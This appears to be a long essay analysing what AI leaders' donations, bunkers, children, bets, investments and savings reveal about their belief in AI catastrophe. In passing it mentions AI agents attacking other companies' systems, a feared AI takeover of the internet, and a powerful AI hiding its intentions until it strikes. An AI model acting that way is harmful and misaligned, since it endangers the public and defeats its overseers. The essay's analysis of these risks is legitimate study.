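A pledge is useful to a company whose products may put people out of work. Anthropic announced its public benefit fund in October 2026, a few weeks before it sold shares to the public and Americans voted on dozens of local measures against data centres. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) discusses the fund alongside Musk's promise that month of $10 billion in shares for American children, a thousand times the size of his 2015 grant. Leaders who worried about public anger but thought extinction from AI absurd would also have had reason to make both promises.

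Money for AI safety can also buy influence over researchers. A company that funds students and laboratories gets to know future employees, and researchers may hesitate to criticize a donor. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from any company trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In January 2015 Musk did not yet run an AI laboratory that needed such researchers, so this motive explains his grant less well than it would explain a gift from Anthropic's founders today.

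Some founders may give money away because they feel uneasy about being so rich, as Amodei's essay suggests. That is an honourable reason, but it doesn't depend on a belief in catastrophic risk, since someone who had made $20 billion from harmless software could feel the same way.

### Political money

Political gifts have fewer of these problems. American donors can't deduct them, and campaigns spend the money quickly. But these gifts affect the donor's business more directly than most charity does.

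Greg Brockman has given millions of dollars of his own money to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws and wants a single national framework. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money came from the company. Its seven founders owned about a tenth of Anthropic, so their share of the cost was about $4 million, or less than $600,000 each. Brockman's gift is therefore better evidence of what he personally wants than Anthropic's is of what its founders want.

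However, the laws Brockman wants don't show what he believes about the risk. Someone who fears a catastrophe may still think that fifty sets of state rules would slow careful American companies and help careless rivals elsewhere. Anthropic's own draft bill would also have overridden some state rules, and that doesn't mean everyone at Anthropic thinks AI is safe. Brockman's stake in OpenAI also gives him enough reason to oppose costly rules, whatever he believes about the risk.

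His gift should still somewhat lower an observer's estimate of the chance that he is worried, because worried people more often want rules than fight them. If 10% of worried leaders in his position would fund such a group, compared with 20% of unworried ones, a 50% estimate falls to 33%. His response to other remedies would help show whether he doubts the danger or only disagrees about the remedy. A leader who opposes state laws but pays to promote a strict national one probably disagrees about the remedy. One who opposes every rule that could delay a model, and proposes no alternative, is more likely to doubt the danger.

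Most political giving has even less to do with AI. La Nación's *La filantropía de Elon Musk, bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that Musk gave the Republican Party at least $275 million before the 2026 elections, more than 27 times his 2015 grant. Musk has a car company, a rocket company and large government contracts, so he has many reasons other than AI to care who wins.

### The most telling gift

Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares gave $5 billion to independent researchers who test the founder's own models for misalignment. The founder would have no say over what they published and would tell nobody about the gift. It would become public years later, perhaps through a tax filing or a lawsuit.

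A gift that large would be a significant sum even for the founder, and it could not be an empty promise because the founder had already paid it. Secrecy would rule out publicity as the motive. The choice of cause would matter most, because the researchers might find something that delayed a release or reduced the value of the founder's remaining shares. An unworried founder would have little reason to pay people to look for such problems, beyond the testing that customers and regulators already expect. If 2% of worried founders and 0.1% of unworried ones would make such a gift, it is 20 times as likely to come from a worried founder, and a 50% estimate that the founder is worried rises to about 95%.

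Musk's 2015 grant had the right aim, but it was small relative to his wealth, he announced it publicly, and he had no AI company whose models the research could make look bad. No leader is known to have made a gift like the imagined one. This is very weak evidence that leaders are unworried, because even most worried founders would never make such a gift, and the public might never learn of one made in secret.

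## Bunkers, supplies and family plans

A shelter protects only the people inside it, whereas money for AI safety research could protect everyone. Leaders have little reason to build shelters for show, and they tend to play down the ones they have built. This suggests that shelters and emergency supplies reflect real fear, though it is often hard to tell what the owner is afraid of.

### What Altman has said about his preparations

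In 2016, when Sam Altman was running Y Combinator and OpenAI was less than a year old, he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, water, batteries, antibiotics, potassium iodide and Israeli army gas masks, as well as land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success* (Hagy, 2023) repeats the list. Altman said his friends talked about the end of the world when they were drunk. According to Business Insider, their favourite theories were a lethal virus, an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

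The supplies suit a war or an epidemic much better than an attack by the superhuman AI that Altman had warned about only a year earlier. Potassium iodide helps protect the thyroid from radioactive fallout, and gold might still buy things if the banks closed.

When Business Insider asked Altman about the list, he replied by email that most of his friends did not expect the world to end. They thought that technology made it more volatile, and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", meaning a small chance of something extreme. He was describing his friends' views rather than giving his own estimate. He said that Big Sur was his favorite place anyway, that he collected the gear "for fun" because it appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he didn't expect to use it. He may have been making light of a real fear, but people do collect such gear as a hobby.

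Altman also seems to be cautious about danger in general, so he might well own gas masks even if he weren't worried about AI. An investor friend told Business Insider that Altman "says we vastly underestimate risk in society". Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he avoided everyone outside his household and disinfected his vegetables until his partner complained about the smell.

In October 2023, a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked Sam Altman whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker ready. Business Insider reports that he said no, though he had "structures", and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". Five months earlier, he had endorsed a statement that advanced AI carries a risk of extinction. His answer showed that he did not regard his structures as protection against that risk, but it did not reveal how likely he thought extinction was.

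Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'* quotes Altman as saying on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker. He said he had been thinking of building a good one, "Not because of AI" but because "people are dropping bombs in the world again". Altman had a motive to leave AI out of it, since admitting that he wanted protection from his own product would alarm customers and politicians. But his explanation is believable, because reinforced concrete does help against bombs.

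In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Harrison Dupré presents Altman's stockpile as something he could turn to after "AI-inflicted armageddon" and says that people like him are backing their words with money. Her evidence is the 2016 list, and Altman has since said twice that his shelters have nothing to do with AI or would be useless against it.

### When a shelter is worth buying

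A simple rule shows why it matters what a shelter can protect against:

value of a shelter = sum over all dangers of (chance of the danger × improvement in survival × value of surviving) − cost

The improvement in survival is how much the shelter raises the owner's chance of living through that danger. Suppose a founder values surviving at $1 billion and can build a shelter for $5 million. The chances below are invented.

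| Danger | Chance | Improvement in survival | Value to the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2% | 10 percentage points | $2 million |
| War | 3% | 20 percentage points | $6 million |
| Misaligned AI, if the founder is unworried | 1% | None | $0 |
| Misaligned AI, if the founder is worried | 25% | None | $0 |

The shelter is worth $8 million to the founder whether they put the risk from AI at 1% or 25%. That is $3 million more than it costs, so they should build it either way, and an observer can't infer their estimate from the decision to build. Fear of AI might even make the shelter slightly less attractive, because surviving a war is worth less to someone who expects AI to kill the survivors.

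The improvements in survival may be too high. Critics cited in Fortune (2024) say private bunkers create a false impression that people can survive a nuclear war. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has advised rich men on the subject, thinks bunkers would probably fail because sealed living spaces are fragile and easily contaminated. But to infer what buyers believe, an observer needs to know how well they think a shelter works, even if they are wrong.

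A shelter would be better evidence of the buyer's beliefs about AI risk if the buyer thought it would help a little in an AI disaster. Suppose it costs $10 million and raises the chance of surviving such a disaster by 2 percentage points. The value of its protection then rises by $200,000 to $8.2 million for the unworried founder and by $5 million to $13 million for the worried one, so only the worried founder should build it.

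Stored food, water and cash would be useful in a milder disaster than human extinction, such as the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned about in September 2026, if it stopped shops and banks from working. A leader who first stored supplies soon after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems that July might have been worried about AI, although ordinary hackers could cause the same trouble.

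A leader without a bunker may still be worried about AI. Someone who is sure that misaligned AI would kill everyone, wherever they hid, has no reason to build a shelter against it.

### Sutskever's bunker

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did connect a bunker with AI. In the summer of 2023, while explaining his plans to a group of new researchers, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". When one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that getting in would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao tells the story in her book *Empire of AI*, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reprints long extracts from her version in The Atlantic. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned such a bunker, so it was probably more than a passing joke.

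Sutskever said the bunker was needed because governments everywhere would want a technology as powerful as AGI and its core scientists would need protection. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, give the same explanation. A bunker might keep out soldiers or kidnappers, but he would have had little reason to think it could save his staff from an AGI that turned on people. If he had expected AGI to do that, he would also have had a very good reason not to release it.

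His remark is therefore good evidence that he believed AI would become extremely powerful. Someone who expected a modest improvement on office software wouldn't imagine governments fighting over its inventors. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", when, in some Christian teaching, God takes believers up to heaven. But the remark is little evidence of whether he feared misalignment, because a person can expect AI to be powerful and perfectly obedient and still fear what governments would do to get it.

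Sutskever's talk of a bunker required no sacrifice from him, and OpenAI does not seem to have built one. Hao reports that in the same months Sutskever, who had spent most of his career making AI more capable, was giving half his time to safety. This is more useful evidence of his beliefs, because it was a real sacrifice for a scientist in a race and a change from his usual work. Safety research can also make a product more reliable, so a scientist who wasn't worried might have done some of it, but probably not for half the week.

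### What other rich people build

In 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker, according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). He told The New Yorker that saying you were buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink, say no more", Fox News reports. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* adds that he compared such purchases to a safety blanket. It also names others who were preparing, including the head of Reddit and a manager at the investment firm Soros Fund Management.

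Hoffman was guessing, and "some kind" of insurance could include a holiday home stocked with food. But if he was roughly right, owning a shelter is weak evidence that a leader is worried about AI. Suppose half of the billionaires who aren't worried about AI have one. Even if every worried leader had one too, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and learning that a leader had a shelter would raise the probability that they were worried from, say, 50% to 67%. If 65% of worried leaders had one, the ratio would be 1.3 and the probability would rise to 57%.

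Demand for expensive bunkers also grew before the current AI boom. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, the builder Rising S told Business Insider that it had sold 232 high-end bunkers in about ten years, 200 of them in the last five. Rushkoff found that rich people used "The Event" to refer to the disaster they had in mind, which might be environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, a virus or a computer hack. RTÉ describes his meeting with five very rich men who wanted to know whether to flee to New Zealand or Alaska, and whether climate change was a bigger risk than biological warfare.

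Mark Zuckerberg has the best-known shelter of any AI leader, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Wired reported in December 2023 that he planned about 5,000 square feet of underground space with its own energy and food supplies. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure* (Smith, 2024) also describes an escape hatch, what looked like a blast-resistant door, and strict secrecy agreements for almost everyone who worked on the site. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was "like a basement". In a longer extract that SarkariForms reprints, he also called it "a hurricane shelter or whatever". His spokesperson told TIME that the county encourages residents to build shelters, and it has offered a tax break for hurricane-resistant rooms for about twenty years.

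Zuckerberg's shelter has a blast-resistant door, which few hurricane shelters need, so he may have had other dangers in mind. But most of the project looks like a family estate. The plans included two mansions, at least 30 bedrooms and 11 treehouses, and by 2026 he owned more than 2,300 acres on the island, according to Fortune (2026). He has long dismissed fears about AI, which suggests that even an elaborate shelter is a poor measure of how much its owner fears AI.

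People often cite Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, as proof that technology insiders are planning to escape, though he does not run a company building the most capable AI. He became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, according to Otago Daily Times' *Thiel appeals consent decision*. Fortune (2017) describes his 477-acre lakeside estate near Wanaka. He wanted to build a 330-metre-long lodge there for 30 guests, with a meditation building. The local council refused permission in 2022, partly because walkers would see too much of the lodge from a public track, which suggests it would have been a poor place to hide. Thiel lost his appeal, and RNZ's *US billionaire Peter Thiel 'abandons' Lake Wānaka lodge build* (2024) reports that he seemed to have given up.

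*The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thiel moved to Buenos Aires in 2026. His reasons, according to a New York Times account repeated in Nuevo Enfoque Urbano's *Peter Thiel has temporarily relocated to Argentina*, included worry about the United States, sympathy with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and an interest in "backup countries" in case of a world conflict. Thiel had also spoken about nuclear war and the possible harms of AI. Others suspected that he was avoiding a proposed California tax on billionaires, though The Spectator points out that he could have moved to Miami, where he already owned property. Argentina is a sensible place to wait out a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, but it offers no obvious protection from a misaligned AI. Thiel had also been establishing himself in other countries since 2011, before OpenAI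 existed, so the move was not much of a change for him.

### Attacks and earthquakes

Leaders also need protection from people who hate their work. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he travelled there to kill Altman and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document he was carrying that called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

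Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether they were aiming at Altman in particular, and that Moreno-Gama had apparently predicted online that AI would cause human extinction. Even a leader who rejects that prediction has to worry about people who believe it.

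So we can't infer anything about an AI company head's p(doom) from guards, thicker walls or a safe room added since then. The attacks can't explain the basements Altman described in 2025, but rich people already had reason to fear burglars and kidnappers. Hoffman said in 2017 that some of them also feared a backlash against Silicon Valley.

Earthquakes give people in San Francisco another reason to keep water and batteries. elmerdata's *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* cites an official estimate of a 72% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more will strike the Bay Area before 2043.

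### Having children

Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, had a son in February 2025. This could suggest that Altman doesn't really expect a catastrophe, since people who thought the world was about to end would probably not have a child. He also talks as if his son will grow up. He says the boy will never know a world, except from history, in which computers weren't smarter than him, and that this won't seem strange to him (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine*).

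Altman endorsed the warning about extinction less than two years before his child was born, and having a child is easy to reconcile with believing that warning. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% still sees a 75% chance that the child will be safe from it. Some couples have children knowing that they both carry the gene for cystic fibrosis and that each child has a one in four chance of having the disease. They may love the child and think its life worth living, even if it is short.

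Having a child also differs from saving for retirement because the rewards start at once. Altman called the first year of parenthood "my favorite thing ever in life by far". A person who expected only ten more years might want to spend them with a family. And at 39, Altman could not have put off the decision indefinitely to see how AI turned out.

Suppose that 50% of worried leaders in Altman's position would have had a child, compared with 60% of unworried ones. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that he was worried should then lower that to about 45% after the birth. The birth is stronger evidence against extreme pessimism. If 15% of people who thought catastrophe almost certain within ten years would have a child, compared with 60% of everyone else, a 10% estimate that Altman is that pessimistic should fall to about 3%. The couple were expecting a second child later in 2026, but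 this adds little evidence, because parents who enjoyed the first year so much would probably want another whatever they thought of AI.

Fatherhood might change how Altman acts without changing what he believes. Many people told him they were glad he was having a child because they thought it would lead him to make better decisions for humanity. In terms of the founder's decision rule, they hoped fatherhood would raise L, the loss he would see in a catastrophe. He answered that he had already wanted to get it right, and still did.

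He used to write his son letters about the challenges of his work, which might have shown what sort of future he expected for the boy. He stopped when he realized that lawyers could demand them in a lawsuit.

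## Bets, investments and savings

A leader's decision to own a bunker or have children is hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a specific probability of catastrophe. A bet has odds, so in principle an observer could work out a leader's p(doom) from the bets the leader would accept. Extinction is hard to bet on, though, because anyone who bet that it would happen couldn't collect their winnings.

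### Odds as a measure of belief

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey described an old way to measure how strongly a person believes something, by proposing a bet and seeing what odds they will take. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely expects the ticket to pay $30 on average, so they should pay no more than $30 for it, and the highest price they will pay shows how likely they think rain is.

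Ramsey thought that measuring beliefs by bets was basically sound but inexact, because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and because an extra $100 means less to someone who is already rich. He also counted ordinary actions as bets. Anyone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. By that definition, Jacob Coxon was betting when he left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested.

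Some later thinkers went further and defined a belief as a readiness to bet at certain odds. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against this in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). Someone who thinks gambling is wrong may turn down every bet but still have opinions about the weather. They also imagine a Zen monk with no desires, who has no reason to prefer one bet to another but can still think rain is likely. They conclude that a degree of belief is more basic than a willingness to bet. On their view, a bet can still be evidence of a belief, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. But a leader who refuses to bet on catastrophe may still think it likely.

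### Money that nobody can collect

A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless to any buyer, because nobody would be alive to collect. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% should pay no more for it than someone with a p(doom) of 1%.

Extinction is the extreme case of a wider problem. Money has state-dependent value, meaning that a dollar can be worth more in some outcomes than in others. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni both studied how to infer beliefs when this is so. The difficulty is that a bet depends on two things multiplied together, the chance of an outcome and the value of money in it. For a small bet, the most that a buyer should pay for the $100 ticket is

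100 × (p × v) ÷ (p × v + 1 − p)

where p is the buyer's probability of a catastrophe and v is the value of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar if it never happens.

| What the buyer expects after a catastrophe | p | v | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors who badly need money | 5.3% | 2 | $10 |
| Money as useful as before | 10% | 1 | $10 |
| Few shops or banks still working | 25% | 1/3 | $10 |
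| Nobody alive | 60% | 0 | $0 |

The three buyers who would pay $10 have very different beliefs, and the most frightened person in the table would pay nothing.

Drèze partly solved this problem. If a person can influence an event, the effort they put into preventing it is separate evidence of how much they mind it. This method works best when everyone knows how much the effort helps, but even AI leaders disagree about whether their own work raises or lowers the risk.

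### A bet on the end of the world

The pessimist can still gain from a bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the danger is fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if humans had permanently lost control but some survived there.

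Ignoring what he would do with the money, Yudkowsky gains from the bet if

100 > (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)^13

where p is his probability that the world ends in the way the bet describes and r is the interest rate, after inflation, at which he could borrow elsewhere for 13 years. If he could borrow at 0%, he would need a p above 50%. But few people can borrow for nothing, and $100 that doubles in 13 years is a loan at about 5.5% a year. Someone whose other loans cost more than that should take Caplan's money even if they think AI is perfectly safe.

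Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colburn. He reports paying Colburn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on the same 2030 date as in the first bet (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the money in less than four years makes this a loan at 19% or more a year. The table shows the lowest p at which each bet pays, treating Colburn's as lasting exactly four years.

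| Interest rate on other loans, after inflation | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colburn's bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

Colburn's bet is therefore the better evidence of fear. Caplan regarded his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky also had a motive other than profit. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world. This was at least partly a joke, but with only $100 at stake, the joke may have been enough reason for Yudkowsky to bet.

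Both men also have to spend the money before the world ends to benefit from it. If Yudkowsky put the $100 aside to help repay Caplan, he would gain nothing by being right.

Caplan says nobody else accepted his terms between the two bets, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. But his argument holds only for extreme pessimists. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for ten years at 5% after inflation. They will owe about $163,000 if the world survives. Someone with a p(doom) of 25% expects to repay 75% of that, or about $122,000, so the loan is a bad deal. It is a good deal only if their p(doom) is above 39%, and even then they may have to live with a crushing debt.

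A rich AI leader who can borrow at 2% should refuse the terms of the 2017 bet unless they put the probability of catastrophe above 35%, so Dario Amodei could turn them down and still sincerely hold his 25% estimate. Someone with $20 billion in shares also has little use for an early payment, however large.

### What Musk would not bet on

Elon Musk has had several chances to bet on his predictions about AI. In 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry's claims, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. According to VentureBeat, Marcus named five things he thought AI would still be unable to do, and other people offered to match his stake. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly made Musk the combined offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

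Musk then brought his forecast forward, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, the sum in the title of Marcus's open letter to Musk. Days later, Marcus wrote that he had heard nothing and that Musk's staff had not answered The Wall Street Journal's questions about the bet. That October, after an investment conference in Riyadh, he said his $1 million offer still stood (Mind Matters). Musk does not seem to have accepted any of these offers.

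At most, Musk's silence is weak evidence about how confident he was in his dates. He may have ignored the bet because $10 million, about one thousandth of 1% of the $812 billion he had by November 2026, was not worth his time.

The offers to bet were about when capable AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Two people can both think there is a 50% chance that it arrives by some date, while one thinks it would then have a 1% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 40%. If they ignore what happens afterwards, they should respond the same way to a bet on the date alone, even though their probabilities of extinction from it are 0.5% and 20%.

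If they do think about what happens afterwards, fear of AI is a reason to refuse the bet. Suppose Musk thought superhuman AI was 60% likely by the deadline and could bet $10 million at even odds. If he thought it was safe, he would expect to gain $2 million on average (60% of $10 million, less 40% of $10 million). If he thought it had a 50% chance of quickly killing everyone, he would win and survive only 30% of the time, and would expect to lose $1 million on average (30% of $10 million, less 40% of $10 million). So his refusal is not evidence that he was pretending to be afraid.

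Marcus did agree to a bet with Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy. This bet is also about AI's abilities. Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that the judges will ask whether AI could do certain tasks by then with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Holden Karnofsky has come closer to betting on disaster, in a wager with Bryan Caplan. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company's staff, though he does not run it. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy, in any year up to 2044, is at least four times as large as in 2024 or no more than half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is worth taking for Karnofsky if he thinks the combined chance of these outcomes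 is above one in six. But fourfold growth, which would take about 7% a year for 20 years, counts the same as a collapse, so the bet does not show how likely he thinks a collapse is. No money changes hands if either man dies before the result is clear, so he would win nothing if humanity went extinct.

No leader of a major AI company appears to have bet publicly on catastrophe. This is very weak evidence about their beliefs, because even people who campaign against the danger almost never make such bets. If 1% of worried leaders and 0.1% of unworried ones would make one, finding no bet lowers the estimated probability that a leader is worried from 50% to 49.8%.

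### Betting against the stock market

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, thinks worried people have an easier way to back their opinion, which is to bet that share prices will fall. In his post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he accepts that nobody can collect after the apocalypse, but says that markets should fall before it as the signs get worse. People at a conference told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because a powerful AI would hide its intentions. He replied that they were predicting that their own arguments would never persuade another investor, and asked why they were already convinced if 20 more years of evidence would convince nobody.

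Cowen repeated the challenge in August 2026 and suggested buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price for a limited time. If that price is far below the current one, the options are cheap and pay only if the market crashes. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and keeping other savings in ordinary investments. Cowen suspects that worried people don't do this because, deep down, they sense that AI won't be so bad.

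The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, would not bet on a market fall because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it kills everyone. He would lose the bet if the economy boomed and could not collect if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that people worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. They think AI will become extremely powerful, which matters more to an investor than the chance that it ends in extinction. Yglesias admits he is a little embarrassed that their advice sounds so much like the optimists'.

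Cowen would not accept Nvidia shares as evidence of what people believe, because they can earn a normal return on shares even if their theory is completely wrong. He argues that only a bet on a fall shows what they really think. Buying Nvidia is indeed poor evidence of fear, since people who expected only big profits bought it too. But a bet on a fall is not much better. For example, $10,000 of put options might pay $200,000 if the market crashed within a year, but only if people survived to collect.

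| Investor | Chance of sudden extinction this year | Chance of a crash that people survive | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears extinction without warning | 3% | 1% | $2,000 |
| Fears a disaster that builds up slowly | 3% | 6% | $12,000 |
| Thinks AI is an overpriced fad | 0% | 10% | $20,000 |

The options best suit an investor who thinks AI is a fad, so if a leader bought them, doubt about the technology would explain the purchase at least as well as fear of it.

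Cowen's argument is strongest against people who expect a gradual disaster, preceded by smaller accidents and growing alarm. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet, which would be an event of this kind. A market crash might well come before the disaster, and put options would then pay out while money was still useful. But someone with billions of dollars does not need another $200,000 in a crisis. An AI chief executive who bet tens of millions on a crash could also cause a scandal, or break the law if the bet relied on secret information about a new model. Many people also fear nuclear war but do not buy options that would pay out if one looked likely.

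The blog Strange Loop Canon identifies another common answer, that nobody can trade on an event so unforeseeable. Cowen replies that if markets misprice such risks, the options should be a bargain. That follows only if the options are priced too low and the market corrects the price before the disaster. An investor who is right about the danger but starts buying ten years early could lose the whole premium every year until then.

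### What interest rates should do

Share prices are a confusing guide to investors' beliefs about AI, because fast growth could raise them and fear of extinction would lower them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes watching real interest rates instead. It argues that expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise these rates, because people who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money.

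The simplest version of their model uses a formula named after the same Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of spending per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. The term ρ measures how much less people care about next year than about this one. A yearly chance of extinction raises ρ. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

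The three economists tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point. The link was consistent, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in interest rates.

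Studies of people who learned that they might live longer or shorter lives offer indirect evidence of how extinction risk might affect saving and investment. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that fear of an early death reduces saving and investment, though a whole economy might react differently from a few families.

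Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online, so they concluded that either powerful AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said in March 2026 that the 30-year rate had reached 2.75%. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth.

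Bond prices are much weaker evidence against investors fearing extinction. If every investor put the chance of extinction within ten years at 20%, the higher of the figures Musk gave Senator Cruz, the formula would add about 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year interest rate, but only about 0.7 points to the 30-year rate if they expected the danger to end after that. Halperin noted that long-term rates had risen by three points or more since the worst of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation, and a 0.7-point rise would be easy to miss among such changes.

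Interest rates have also moved in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. Long-term rates fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner.

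On the simplest reading, each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty). But this requires figures that are hard to believe. If extreme outcomes explained everything, the 30 releases together would have cut their yearly probability by almost three percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including that AI makes rich people richer, and the rich save more of their income. Caleb Maresca of New York University offers another, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The rate falls because the gains go to shareholders, while others fear for their wages and put more into safe bonds.

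These disputes concern what millions of investors think, and AI leaders may think something else. But the model does give a benchmark for an individual, because it implies that someone who expects either extinction or enormous wealth should save less and borrow more. Heavy borrowing by an AI company is not a sign of fear, though. Halperin mentions a bond sale of about $27 billion by Meta, but the company was borrowing to build data centres, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is the least worried of the leaders.

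### Saving for old age

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around by then.

At 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 in 30 years. If a dollar in old age is worth as much to someone as a dollar today, they should save unless they put the chance of dying or losing the money first at more than 77%. Someone with a p(doom) of 25% should therefore still save. Soares's choice not to save for retirement is evidence of a much more extreme belief, consistent with the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

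Many people who have never thought about AI also save nothing for retirement, because they are poor, impatient or disorganized. These explanations seem less likely for someone who runs a research institute and gives a reason for his choice. Suppose 30% of people in his position who thought catastrophe almost certain would stop saving, compared with 3% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, which would raise a 50% probability that he holds the belief to 91%. Telling a journalist about his choice helps his cause, but he will bear the financial loss himself if he is wrong.

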